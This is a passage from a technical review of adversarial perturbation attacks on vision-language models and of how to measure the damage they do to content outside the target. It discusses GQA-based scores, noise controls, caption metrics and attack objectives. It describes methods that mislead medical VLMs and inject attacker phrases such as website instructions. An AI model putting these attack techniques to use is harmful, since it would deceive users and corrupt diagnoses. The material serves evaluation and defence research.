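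In heatmaps of the image regions that most influenced the classification, the attack also broke up the compact peaks over the main object and moved them towards the background. Still, Hu and colleagues' results are stronger evidence that a few pixels can have a large effect than that a change in one region affects distant ones, because the lines can pass directly over an object. Thin lines also touch a much larger share of the encoder's patches than of the pixels. The attack's objective also explicitly pushes the image away from its original content, so the wrong captions and answers were intended.

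Medical images provide a closer test of how background changes affect VLMs. *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) presents MedFocusLeak, an attack that uses a segmentation model to find the diagnostically important region and perturbs the image only in background patches. In one case, a VLM described a brain scan as showing a mass that might be a metastasis. After the attack, it reported no abnormal masses.

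With a perturbation budget of 16, MedFocusLeak scored 0.79 on InternVL and 0.48 on GPT-5, compared with 0.69 and 0.40 for the best earlier attacks. A language model assigned these scores under instructions to reward subtle changes to the diagnosis, so they don't measure the share of patients who would be misdiagnosed. Part of the effect appears to come from shifting the surrogate's attention from the diagnostic region to the background. When Ghosh and colleagues removed the loss term that causes this shift, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.55 on QwenVL and from 0.46 to 0.27 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

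Ghosh and colleagues say that MedFocusLeak perturbs text inputs as well as images, so its results can't be attributed to background changes alone. With only the image component, the score on QwenVL was 0.47. The attack also relies on a segmentation model to separate the background from the diagnostic region. If the mask misses the edge of a tumour, some of the perturbation will fall on the tumour.

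## Measuring the damage with unrelated questions

The most direct way to measure collateral damage is to ask a model about content outside the target, before and after the attack. Cao and colleagues built such a test from GQA, a large collection of questions and answers about photographs.

### The GQA protocol

Each test case consists of an image, a target question and an unrelated question. The target question comes from GQA, and GPT-4o writes the false answer that the attacker tries to get from the model. In one example, the target question is what the crate to the right of some apples is made of. The model originally answers "wood", and the attacker wants it to answer "metal".

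The unrelated question and its correct answer also come from GQA. The question concerns a region that does not overlap with the target's. For the picture with the crate, the question is whether the model sees ripe apples.

Cao and colleagues then kept only the cases that all the victim models answered correctly on the original image, which left 1,065 triplets. Every model starts with 100 percent accuracy on the unrelated questions, so every error after the attack is a change from a right answer to a wrong one.

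For each image, the attacker computes a perturbation with a budget of 8, using 200 steps that change each pixel value by at most 1. The victim model then answers both questions about the attacked image. Let $T_i$ be 1 if the model gives the attacker's answer for triplet $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $U_i$ be 1 if it still answers the unrelated question correctly. With $n$ triplets,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} T_i, \qquad \text{CleanACC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i$$

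A fine-grained attacker wants both numbers to be high.

### Results for earlier attacks

Cao and colleagues compared their method with five earlier attacks. Two, SU and BSR, come from research on image classifiers. The table shows the results, in percent, for the other three, which were designed for VLMs. For these three, the attacker computed the perturbation on the same vision encoder that the victim model uses, so the results apply to an attacker who knows the encoder.

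| Model | MF-it: ASR | MF-it: CleanACC | MF-ii: ASR | MF-ii: CleanACC | Chain of Attack: ASR | Chain of Attack: CleanACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 70.23 | 70.33 | 64.04 | 72.49 | 81.69 | 60.94 |
| InstructBLIP | 59.44 | 80.28 | 57.65 | 77.37 | 76.81 | 70.14 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 58.97 | 70.33 | 57.37 | 66.20 | 64.55 | 65.88 |
| LLaVA | 47.04 | 74.65 | 46.10 | 70.99 | 61.22 | 64.60 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 40.19 | 78.40 | 39.34 | 80.66 | 51.55 | 73.99 |

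Chain of Attack has the highest ASR and the lowest CleanACC on every model. On BLIP-2, SU has an ASR of 57.09 percent and a CleanACC of 80.09 percent. It produces the attacker's answer about 25 points less often than Chain of Attack, but the model answers unrelated questions correctly 19 points more often.

Attacks with a higher ASR do not always damage more of the unrelated answers. MF-it has a higher ASR than MF-ii on all five models, but it also leaves more unrelated answers correct on InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA. On MiniGPT-4, Chain of Attack has an ASR 7 points higher than MF-ii, but its CleanACC is only 0.3 points lower.

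It's also unclear whether Chain of Attack does more damage because it is stronger or because its objective pushes the image away from its original content. Running the attack without that part of the objective would show how much of the damage that part causes. A stronger attack does not have to do more damage, since IPGA, the method Cao and colleagues propose, has a higher ASR and a higher CleanACC than Chain of Attack on all five models.

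### What two separate averages hide

A fine-grained attack succeeds on an image only if the model gives the attacker's answer and also answers the unrelated question correctly. ASR and CleanACC do not show how often both happen on the same image. They only set limits on it:

$$\max(0,\; \text{ASR} + \text{CleanACC} - 1) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} T_i U_i \;\le\; \min(\text{ASR},\; \text{CleanACC})$$

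For Chain of Attack on BLIP-2, the percentages correspond to 870 successful attacks and 649 correct answers to unrelated questions. The table shows the largest and smallest possible overlap between the two.

| Outcome for the image | Fewest joint successes | Most joint successes |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's answer, unrelated answer correct | 454 | 649 |
| Attacker's answer, unrelated answer wrong | 416 | 221 |
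| Attack failed, unrelated answer correct | 195 | 0 |
| Attack failed, unrelated answer wrong | 0 | 195 |

The attacks therefore succeeded and left the unrelated answer intact on between 42.6 and 60.9 percent of images, which is between 52 and 75 percent of the successful attacks.

For SU on BLIP-2, the same calculation gives 37.2 to 57.1 percent. This range overlaps with the one for Chain of Attack, so the published averages are not enough to determine which is the better fine-grained attack, even though the two attacks differ by 19 points in CleanACC.

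If the two outcomes were independent, the joint rate for Chain of Attack would be 49.8 percent. It is probably lower, because some images are likely to be easier to disturb than others, and on those the attack would tend to both reach its target and spoil the unrelated answer. Counting how many images fall under each of the four outcomes would give the actual rate without new experiments.

### Sampling error

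With 1,065 questions, chance has a modest effect on each score. If the questions are independent, the standard error of a share $p$ is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error for the CleanACC of Chain of Attack on BLIP-2 is $\sqrt{0.609 \times 0.391 / 1065}$, or 1.5 percentage points, so the 95 percent interval is about 58 to 64 percent. The standard error for SU is 1.2 points. If the two results are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is 1.9 points. The gap of 19 points is about ten times that, so it can't plausibly be due to the choice of questions.

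The gaps between MF-it and MF-ii are much less certain. On BLIP-2, the CleanACC of MF-ii is 2.2 points higher, with a standard error of about 2.0. On the three models where MF-it did better on both scores, the gaps in CleanACC are 2.9 to 4.1 points, or 1.6 to 2.1 standard errors. These exceptions to the pattern may be partly due to chance.

A paired comparison could be more precise, because both attacks face the same questions. On LLaVA, MF-it left 39 more unrelated answers correct than MF-ii, a gap of 3.7 points. The standard error of this gap depends on how many answers were spoiled by only one of the two attacks. It would be 1.1 points with 150 such answers and 1.9 points with 400, but the published averages don't include this number.

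These errors do not include variability in the attack itself. For example, a different false answer from GPT-4o could lead to a different perturbation and different damage on the same image.

### How much damage would a harmless change do?

Cao and colleagues report no results for random noise of the same size as the perturbation, so it is hard to say how much of the loss in CleanACC comes from aiming at the target and how much almost any change to the image would cause.

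VLMs sometimes change their answers after harmless edits. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) tested this by shifting images by up to 16 pixels, cropping or padding them slightly, rescaling them, rotating them by 30 degrees and overlaying text. In one case, a two-pixel shift changed a model's answer from "yes" to "no" when it was asked whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies. Across five open models, 4 to 9 percent of the edited images received a different answer from the original. Each image had 27 edited versions, and for most of the models, the answer changed at least once for between a quarter and a half of the images.

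The GQA test makes this instability look like damage because it includes only questions the model first answered correctly. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) shifted the images shown to a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B. This turned 694 right answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into right ones. An ordinary accuracy score would show a net loss of 76 answers, but a test filtered like GQA would count all 694 losses and none of the gains. Some of the original right answers were probably lucky guesses too, which any disturbance could reverse.

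Ordinary instability is unlikely to be the main explanation for LLaVA. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that harmless edits changed about 4 percent of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers, whereas the three attacks in the table made 25 to 35 percent of LLaVA's answers to unrelated questions wrong. The comparison is rough because the questions and model sizes differ, and shifting an image is different from adding noise to it.

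MiniGPT-4 is a more doubtful case. After a defence that rebuilds the image had cut the attack success rate of MF-ii and Chain of Attack to about 8 percent, the model still answered only about 75 percent of the unrelated questions correctly. This isn't a clean control, because the defence also alters the image, but it suggests that much of MiniGPT-4's 34-point loss may have little to do with the target.

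The simplest control is to randomly add 8 to or subtract 8 from each pixel value and ask the same questions. If LLaVA then scored 96 percent, the damage due to Chain of Attack would be about 31 points rather than 35. A closer control would shuffle the attack's own perturbation values across the image, keeping the size of every change but destroying the pattern. An evaluator could also run the full attack with the true answer as its target. Any damage would then come from the optimisation, not from making the model give a false answer.

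### Easy, guessable and related questions

Each image has only one unrelated question, so CleanACC cannot distinguish between two kinds of damage. One attack might ruin every answer about 40 percent of the images and leave the other images intact. Another might spoil 40 percent of the answers about every image. Both would have a CleanACC of 60 percent. With five unrelated questions per image, the first attack would leave all five answers correct on 60 percent of the images. The second would do so on only $0.6^5$, or about 8 percent, if its errors were independent.

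The filter also favours easy questions. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that models were much more likely to be right when their answers stayed the same under harmless edits, and that the stability of small models' answers helped predict whether a large model would be right. By requiring every victim model to answer correctly, Cao and colleagues probably selected questions with unusually stable answers. An attack could do more damage to answers to the harder questions that users also ask. Selecting easy questions makes the damage look smaller, while the loss of lucky answers makes it look larger, and nobody has measured which effect is greater.

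Yes/no questions bring in another problem, because a model can be right by chance. Suppose that a share $s$ of the answers survives the attack and that the model guesses the rest, with probability $g$ of being right. The observed accuracy $A$ and the surviving share are then related by

$$A = s + (1-s)g \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s = \frac{A-g}{1-g}$$

If guesses were never right, the CleanACC of 60.94 percent for Chain of Attack on BLIP-2 would mean that 61 percent of the answers survived. If guesses were right 30 percent of the time, the share would be 44 percent. If every question were yes/no and each guess were a fair coin flip, it would be 22 percent. The true figure depends on the mix of questions and on how the model guesses, since a model that has lost the visual evidence may lean towards "yes" or "no".

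Cao and colleagues illustrate three unrelated questions for open models. Two are yes/no questions, and the third asks what a mountain is covered in, so a model could guess "snow" without looking at the picture. They used GQA's balanced question set, which limits how often the most common answer is right, but a model can still guess when a question has only two possible answers.

A yes/no question can also miss damage that is visible in the rest of the answer. In one example, the attacker changes the colour of a car, and the unrelated question is whether the model sees any small birds or dogs. LLaVA correctly answers "no" for both the original and the attacked image, and adds that there is a large bird, which it calls a crane in the original and an ostrich in the attacked image. The example appears as a case of preserved content, which is accurate for the yes/no answer, but LLaVA would have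 got a question about the species wrong on one of the two images.

Finally, two regions can be separate in the image but connected in meaning. If an attack makes a model interpret the snow under a skier as sand, the model may sensibly describe the white hill behind the skier as a dune, and that change is not collateral damage.

A connection can also hide damage. In the crate example, the attacker's target text says that the crate to the right of the apples is made of metal. An attack that pulls the whole image towards this sentence also pulls it towards apples, so the model is likely to keep reporting them. This may partly explain why MF-it and MF-ii look much less harmful here than they did on image descriptions in *ADVEDM*.

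### A test with many questions per image

*Answer It or Not?* (Bai, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports a score that avoids some of these problems. The perturbations it studies protect privacy by making a VLM reply "unknown" to questions about private details, such as the number on a credit card, but still answer general questions. The study used 200 images, 240 questions about private details and 190 general ones. Each image received between 20 and 180 questions, about 47 on average.

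Their preservation score is the share of general questions for which the model's answer stays very close to its answer on the original image, with a score above 0.9 on BERTScore, an automatic measure that compares the word vectors of two texts. Because the reference is the model's own earlier answer, there is no need to filter for correct answers. The attacker used only 5 percent of the general questions to compute the perturbation, so the score mostly reflects questions that were not used in the attack.

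On BLIP-2, the attacks also damaged answers that they did not optimise. When Bai and colleagues ran an earlier attack, CroPA, on the private questions alone, the model replied "unknown" to 91.3 percent of them, but only 55.3 percent of the general answers survived. Another attack, Multi-P, succeeded on 84.0 percent of the private questions and preserved 82.0 percent of the general answers. Again, a stronger attack did not always do more damage, as the weakest attack, ITA, succeeded on 51.6 percent of the private questions but preserved fewer general answers than Multi-P, at 78.5 percent. The budget was 16, twice that of Cao and colleagues, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

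The experiments also include something close to a noise control. When Bai and colleagues applied the BLIP-2 perturbations to LLaVA-1.5, only 10 to 14 percent of the private answers changed, and 95 to 97 percent of the general answers were preserved. A perturbation that mostly fails on a model thus seems to do little harm to its general answers, even with a budget of 16. This suggests that most of the damage to LLaVA in the GQA test comes from the attack rather than from noise. A high preservation score also means little without a high success rate, since an attack that fails can preserve general answers too.

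On MiniGPT-4, the transferred perturbations had lower preservation scores, between 80 and 89 percent. The attacks also changed 31 to 42 percent of the private answers on this model, so the lower scores could be due to more effective attacks or a less stable model.

The questions are less convincing. Many ask whether the image shows some common thing, such as a stove, a mailbox or skyscrapers. For most photographs the answer is "no", so a model that could no longer see anything in the image could still answer correctly. Others, such as what the scene might smell like, have no definite answer. Some overlap with the private content. For example, whether the image contains text is related to the number on a credit card. BERTScore may also be a poor measure for one-word answers, because opposites such as "yes" and "no" appear in similar contexts and can have similar vectors.

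### A stricter test

A better test would combine the clear target questions of the GQA protocol with many unrelated questions per image. Ten questions about different objects, covering colour, number, position and identity, would show whether the damage is concentrated in a few images. Most should require a specific answer rather than a yes or no. For the yes/no questions, the evaluator could follow NaturalBench, a benchmark that Rosenfeld and colleagues used, and pair each question with two images that have different correct answers. If a model earns credit only for getting both right, one that guesses at random on each image succeeds 25 percent of the time instead of 50, and one that always answers "no" never succeeds.

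To check that a question is unrelated to the target, the evaluator could make an ordinary, visible edit to the target, such as replacing the wooden crate with a metal one. If a model then changes its answer about another object, that answer depends on the target and the question should not count.

The evaluator would then ask every remaining question about the original image, the attacked image and the noise controls, including questions the model gets wrong on the original. Counting changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right, as Wani and colleagues do, would distinguish a general loss of stability from a loss of correct answers. The evaluator should also record whether the attack on each image reached its target, so that readers can see the damage among successful attacks.

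Answers about the same image are not independent, so ten questions provide less information than ten separate images. With $m$ images, $k$ questions per image and a correlation of $\rho$ between answers about the same image, the effective number of questions is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With 400 images, ten questions each and a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is about 1,081, slightly more than the 1,065 in the GQA test, and the evaluator would compute far fewer perturbations. Cao and colleagues needed about 94 seconds per image for Chain of Attack on one graphics card, so 400 images would take about 10 hours, compared with 28 hours for 1,065.

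## Measuring the damage in captions and free answers

A question about content unrelated to the target tests only what the evaluator thought to ask about. A caption or a free answer can also reveal errors nobody anticipated, such as an object the model invented. But free text is harder to score, because two correct captions of the same picture rarely mention the same things in the same words.

### Similarity to a reference text

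Evaluators of global attacks usually compare the model's caption with the target text, as Zhao and colleagues did with BLIP-2. This comparison doesn't use the original picture, so it can't detect what the caption has lost.

Suppose the original caption lists an apple and four other objects, and the target text is "a baseball". Suppose also that each object adds one vector of length 1 to a caption's vector, and that vectors for different objects are perpendicular. The cosine similarities are then as follows.

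| Caption of the attacked image | Similarity to target text | Similarity to original caption |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball, all four other objects | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Baseball, three other objects, one wrong object | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Baseball only | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Apple, three other objects, one wrong object | 0.00 | 0.80 |

If the caption gets one of the other objects wrong, its similarity to the target stays at 0.45, and if it omits all four, the similarity rises to 1. Real text encoders don't follow this pattern as exactly, but a caption that still mentions the books and the pencils will generally match "a baseball" less well than one that omits them.

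Some evaluators compare the captions of the original and attacked images instead. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues cite high similarity between the two as evidence that hiding one region left the rest of the picture intact. *Do Not Leave a Gap* subtracts this similarity from 1 to measure what it calls semantic drift. The similarity falls when an attack causes damage, but also when the attack works. In the example, it is 0.80 both for a perfect attack and for one that fails to change the apple and damages something else.

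### Scoring only the attacked object

Nie and colleagues point out that researchers often validated earlier attacks with coarse global metrics. Their main test of V-Attack uses 300 photographs. GPT-4o names a prominent object in each one and proposes a replacement from the same broad category, such as a rhinoceros for an elephant. The victim model then describes the attacked image in one sentence and answers three questions GPT-4o wrote about the original object.

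A language model scores each response by keyword. A response gets 1 if it contains the target word or a closely related term but not the original word, 0 if it contains the original word but not the target, and 0.5 if it contains both or neither. The attack success rate is the average of these scores.

As in the scoring of *Chain of Attack*, an attack can earn half a point just by disrupting an answer. An attack that made every answer omit both words would score 0.5, more than the 0.411 that M-Attack averaged on the questions. V-Attack's average of 0.560 could mean that 56 percent of the answers named only the target and the rest named only the original object, or that 12 percent named only the target and 88 percent earned half a point. MF-it, which had little effect in this test, scored at most 0.051 on any model, so at most about a tenth of its responses earned half a point. If a stronger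 attack earns many half points, the attack therefore probably caused most of them, rather than ordinary vagueness.

In an example from Nie and colleagues' appendix, the original object is a teddy bear, and the model was asked what is nestled between two plush figures. Its answer, a bowl of pasta, scored 0.5, whereas the correct answer would have scored 0.

All three questions concern the attacked object, and the keyword rule ignores the rest of the caption. A caption about a toy dinosaur and a toy rhinoceros scored 1 for changing an elephant into a rhinoceros. Another scored 1 for describing a cut apple with a small insect inside in place of a bunch of bananas. If the photographs contain no dinosaur or insect, the captions introduce new errors, but they would score 1 either way. Nie and colleagues highlight surviving content in six captions from GPT-4o, such as a black office telephone next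 to the attacked object. They don't report how much content survived across the whole test, in either the paper or its appendix.

### Questions whose answers should stay the same

TA-VLM, a dataset that Jang and colleagues released in 2024, includes questions about unrelated content. It contains 100 photographs, each with a target object, a description of the replacement and about ten questions. After the replacement, the answers to 502 of the 1,001 questions should stay the same and the other 499 should change.

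The reference answers come from models, not people. An image generator paints the replacement over the target in a copy of the photograph, and five VLMs answer each question about both the original and the edited copy. This has the advantage that indirect consequences of the replacement, such as the apple no longer counting as fruit, appear in the reference answers. The score then depends on which reference answer is closer to the victim's answer about the attacked image:

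$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \cos(a_{\text{edit}}, a_{\text{adv}}) \ge \cos(a_{\text{orig}}, a_{\text{adv}}) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $a_{\text{orig}}$, $a_{\text{edit}}$ and $a_{\text{adv}}$ are the answers about the original, edited and attacked images. For a question whose answer should change, this is a reasonable test of whether the attack moved the answer in the right direction. But an answer unrelated to both $a_{\text{orig}}$ and $a_{\text{edit}}$ could be closer to either one, so an attack that turned every answer into nonsense might score around 0.5.

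The score does not work for questions whose answers should stay the same. If a model gives identical answers about the original and the edited copy, the two cosines are equal and the score is always 1, even if the victim outputs that a wooden table is made of metal or produces gibberish.

If the reference answers differ only in wording, the score depends on that wording. Suppose the question is what the table is made of, and the reference answer is "wood" for the original image and "brown wood" for the edited copy. With simple word counts as vectors, the attacked answer "wood" has a cosine of 1 with the original answer and 0.71 with the edited one, so it scores 0 even though the attack didn't change it. The wrong answer "brown metal" has cosines of 0 and 0.5, so it scores 1. The sentence encoders that Jang and colleagues used capture meaning better than word counts do, but an answer's score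 still depends on which of two equally correct answers it matches more closely.

This flaw probably doesn't affect the main results, which seem to leave out the questions whose answers should stay the same. The paper's main tables aren't labeled with the questions they cover, but their majority-vote scores match multiples of 1/499 to three decimal places. Only about half of all three-decimal scores would do so by chance.

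For the other 502 questions, Jang and colleagues say that the similarity scores were nearly identical across attacks. They report only each attack's average rank and its Elo rating, which reflects how often one competitor beats another. The ranks of three attacks would average 2 without ties, but here they average 1.29, so the attacks must often have tied. The highest and lowest Elo ratings are 22 points apart, so under the usual formula the higher-rated attack would win about 53 percent of comparisons. These figures compare the attacks with each other but don't show how many answers each one preserved.

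### Disruption and the attacker's content

V-Attack's scoring and the TA-VLM score both combine the loss of the original answer with the appearance of the attacker's content. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) scores the two separately. It studies universal attacks, in which an attacker optimises one image to push models towards a fixed phrase, such as an instruction to visit a website, whatever the user asks. A pretrained network converts this image into a perturbation with a budget of 16, which the attacker can add to any picture.

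Liu and Lao produced 21 such images using seven phrases and three groups of surrogate models. They applied each one to seven pictures, including photographs and screenshots, and asked up to four open VLMs 15 ordinary questions about each result. This gave 6,615 pairs of answers, each with one answer about the clean picture and one about the attacked picture.

An answer counts as disrupted if its text similarity to the clean answer is below 0.85. This similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total number of characters in both answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model, also judged how much each answer had changed and whether it contained the attacker's content.

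| Measure | Share of answer pairs |
|---|---|
| Text similarity below 0.85 | 66.4% |
| Substantial or complete change, according to the judge | 46.6% |
| Any content related to the attacker's phrase | 0.756% (50 pairs) |
| The phrase itself, word for word or nearly so | 0.030% (2 pairs) |

In one of the two verbatim cases, the image was a screenshot of Python code, which the model transcribed correctly from the clean version. Given the attacked version, the model described a web browser with several open tabs and gave the attacker's web address. Checking only for the target phrase would count this as a successful attack without measuring the loss of the code.

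A third of the pairs come from BLIP-2, which had a disruption rate of zero on both measures. For the other three models, about 99.6 percent of answers fell below the threshold, and the judge rated about 70 percent as substantially or completely changed. Liu and Lao suggest that BLIP-2's Q-Former may filter out the perturbation, but they also list the pretrained network and reduced image resolution as possible causes. The Q-Former doesn't protect against all attacks, since those that Cao and colleagues tested on BLIP-2 made many of its answers wrong with half the perturbation budget.

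Rewording partly explains the difference between the two disruption rates. On Qwen2-VL-2B, every answer fell below the similarity threshold, but the judge rated only 56.2 percent as substantially or completely changed. Character matching tracks meaning poorly. For example, "On a sofa lies a cat" has a similarity of 0.46 to "A cat on a sofa" and would count as disrupted, while "A car on a sofa" has a similarity of 0.93 and would count as unchanged.

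Disruption was about 88 times as common as any attacker content by the text measure, and about 62 times as common by the judge's. These ratios are specific to this attack. Liu and Lao think the pretrained network erases much of the phrase, whereas the attacks in the GQA test often produced the attacker's answer. The phrases also don't correspond to a target object in the picture, so the results can't show how well a fine-grained attack would preserve everything else.

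### Counting the items in a caption

Listing the items in both captions measures damage more directly. The following captions are invented examples for an attack meant to make the model identify an apple as a baseball.

- **Original image:** "An apple on three books, next to alphabet blocks, two yellow pencils and a drawing."
- **Attacked image:** "A baseball on some books, next to letter blocks and two green pencils, with a glove behind them."

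Not counting the apple and the baseball, the original caption contains seven items: books, the number of books, alphabet blocks, pencils, the number of pencils, their colour and a drawing. The attacked caption contains six.

- **Kept:** the books, the blocks, the pencils and the number of pencils.
- **Lost:** the number of books, the yellow colour and the drawing.
- **New:** the green colour and the glove.

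If $O$ is the set of non-target items in the original caption and $O'$ the set in the attacked caption, the rates are

$$\text{kept} = \frac{|O \cap O'|}{|O|} = \frac{4}{7}, \qquad \text{lost} = \frac{|O \setminus O'|}{|O|} = \frac{3}{7}, \qquad \text{new} = \frac{|O' \setminus O|}{|O'|} = \frac{2}{6}$$

V-Attack's rule would give this caption the full score of 1. The rates also depend on how the evaluator counts.

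| Way of counting | Kept | Lost | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and details, matched by meaning | 57% | 43% | 33% |
| Objects and details, matched by exact words | 43% | 57% | 50% |
| Objects only, matched by meaning | 75% | 25% | 25% |

Exact matching treats "letter blocks" as new and "alphabet blocks" as lost. Counting only objects misses the change in the pencils' colour.

*Do Not Leave a Gap* uses similar formulas for attacks that hide an object. A parser extracts the objects from each caption, and one version of the score for new objects reduces phrases to their main noun, so that "salt shaker" matches "shaker", but this would also match "apple tree" with "pine tree". The printed formula for preserved objects includes the hidden object in $O$, so a perfect attack on a caption with five objects would score only 80 percent.

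*Do Not Leave a Gap* runs a separate detection model on the attacked image to check whether a new object in the caption is really in the picture. This avoids penalising a caption for mentioning something real that the original caption left out. But the perturbation might also mislead the detector. Since the attack adds no real objects, running the detector on the original image would be safer.

Omissions are the hardest changes to interpret. The pencils' new colour contradicts the picture, but the drawing may be missing only because the caption mentions other things. V-Attack uses one-sentence captions in its test, which leave little room for a full list. If the model mentions the drawing in 80 percent of its captions for the original image, a single caption would omit it 20 percent of the time without any damage, but five independent captions would all omit it only about 0.03 percent of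 the time. The evaluator can therefore generate several captions for each image, or ask directly about the drawing when a caption omits it.

### Errors by a model used as judge

A language model can recognise that "letter blocks" and "alphabet blocks" mean the same thing, but it makes errors of its own. If a share $p$ of captions contain real damage, and the judge flags a share $s$ of the damaged captions and a share $f$ of the undamaged ones, the measured damage is

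$$m = ps + (1-p)f \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, a measured rate of 20 percent corresponds to a true rate of 12.5 percent. False alarms matter most when the event is rare. In *VisInject*, a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent would account for about 33 of the 50 pairs counted as containing attacker content.

Liu and Lao checked their judge on about 100 pairs against what they call a human labeller, but the labeller was another model, Claude Opus 4.7. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.64 for disruption and 0.77 for the attacker's content. This shows that the two models applied the instructions similarly, but they could share the same errors.

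Nie and colleagues compared four language models as scorers for V-Attack, and their average scores for each victim model and task differed by at most 0.033. Similar averages don't guarantee that the scorers agreed on individual responses, and agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (2026) cites a finding from text-only tests that nine model judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. By the formula for correlated answers in the previous section, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. Four judges with that correlation would provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Even perfect scorers would not detect collateral damage under V-Attack's rule, because it considers only two keywords.

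Comparisons between attacks are unreliable if the judge's error rates differ from one attack to another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of language models that judge the safety of text answers, found that the judges' accuracy depended heavily on the combination of attack and victim model. Suppose two attacks on images each damage 12.5 percent of captions, and the judge catches 90 percent of the damaged captions from each. If one attack produces more awkward wording and raises the false-alarm rate from 10 to 20 percent, its measured damage rises from 20 to about 29 percent. To correct for this, people would need to label a sample of captions for each combination of attack and victim model, checking each caption against the original image.

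## Adding the unchanged content to the objective

An attack that ignores unrelated answers can be changed to take them into account by adding a second term to its loss:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L_{\text{target}}(x+\delta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{keep}}(x+\delta)$$

$L_{\text{keep}}$ rises when content outside the target changes, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much progress on the target the attacker will give up to prevent those changes. Researchers used such terms against segmentation networks and multi-label classifiers years before they attacked VLMs. The task is easier with these earlier models because, unlike VLMs, they output a list of every label that should stay the same.

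### Hiding pedestrians from a segmentation network

In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) attacked a segmentation network on street scenes. They wanted it to miss all pedestrians but keep its other labels, so their target specified a label for every pixel. Background pixels kept the label the network had originally given them, and each pedestrian pixel took the label of the nearest background pixel, so a person standing on a pavement would be labelled as pavement.

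The two groups of pixels have separate weights in the loss:

$$J^{\omega} = \frac{1}{|I|}\Big\{ \omega \sum_{(i,j) \in P} J_{ij} + (1-\omega) \sum_{(i,j) \in B} J_{ij} \Big\}$$

$P$ contains the pedestrian pixels, $B$ contains the background pixels, and $I$ contains both. $J_{ij}$ measures how far the network's prediction is from the desired label at one pixel. Without the weight $\omega$, the background dominates the objective because it is much larger. If pedestrians covered 1 percent of the picture, $\omega$ would have to be 0.99 for the two groups to count equally.

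Metzen and colleagues computed a universal perturbation with a budget of 10 from 1,700 training images. It had the following effects on new images.

| Weight $\omega$ | None | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian pixels hidden | 41% | 70% | 83% | 88% | 92% |
| Background labels preserved | 96% | 94% | 91% | 89% | 86% |

The trade-off between hiding pedestrians and preserving the background gets worse at higher weights. Going from no weighting to 0.9 hides 29 percentage points more of the pedestrian pixels and preserves 2 points less of the background. Going from 0.999 to 0.9999 hides only 4 points more and preserves 3 points less. At 0.9999, 14 percent of the background labels have changed, and Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that a person who inspected the resulting map closely would probably find it suspicious.

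Much of this damage comes from using one perturbation for every image. Computing a separate perturbation for each image hid the pedestrians and preserved the background almost perfectly. A larger budget also helped. On the training images, the attack hid all the pedestrians at budgets of both 10 and 20, but it preserved 89 percent of the background labels at 20, compared with 87 percent at 10.

Metzen and colleagues also set the loss at a pixel to zero whenever the network's confidence in the desired label exceeds 0.75. A road pixel with a confidence of 0.9 therefore has no influence on the attack until its confidence falls to 0.75. Without this cut-off, an ordinary classification loss would keep falling as a correct label became more certain, so the attack would keep optimizing background pixels that were not at risk of changing label, possibly making it less effective at hiding pedestrians.

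*Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models* (2021) replaces each target pixel's label with the one the network ranked second. This probably requires a smaller perturbation than using a neighbour's label.

### Labels that depend on each other

A multi-label classifier decides separately for each label on a list whether it applies to the picture. *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) defines a targeted attack on such a model by two sets of labels, one to change and one to hold fixed. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024), in *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks*, compared several ways of handling the fixed set. A plain attack ignores it. Another adds the classifier's loss on the fixed labels to the objective. Their own method, GMLA, makes that loss a constraint:

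$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L_T(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_K(x+\delta) = L_K(x)$$

$L_T$ is the classifier's loss on the labels to change, and $L_K$ is its loss on the labels to keep. The table gives results for one target label, with a perturbation budget of about 2.6 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. In each cell, the first figure is the share of images on which the attack changed the target label. The second figure is the share of unrelated labels that flipped on those images.

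| Classifier and dataset | Target only | Added loss | Constraint (GMLA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-GCN, Pascal VOC (35 labels) | 100.0% / 4.9% | 99.9% / 3.0% | 100.0% / 2.7% |
| ML-Decoder, Pascal VOC | 99.7% / 5.3% | 99.1% / 2.7% | 99.1% / 2.7% |
| ML-GCN, NUS-WIDE (116 labels) | 99.7% / 1.5% | 96.4% / 0.4% | 99.2% / 0.5% |
| ML-Decoder, NUS-WIDE | 98.8% / 4.1% | 73.6% / 1.0% | 95.1% / 1.1% |

The added loss prevents about 40 to 75 percent of the unwanted flips. It usually lowers the success rate only slightly, but on ML-Decoder with NUS-WIDE the rate falls by 25 points. The constraint recovers most of those points with almost the same collateral damage. The flip rates cover only successful attacks, so they can make a method that succeeds on few images look better than it is. An attack based on linear programming flipped 0.1 percent of unrelated labels for ML-GCN on Pascal VOC, but it changed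 the target on only 56 percent of images.

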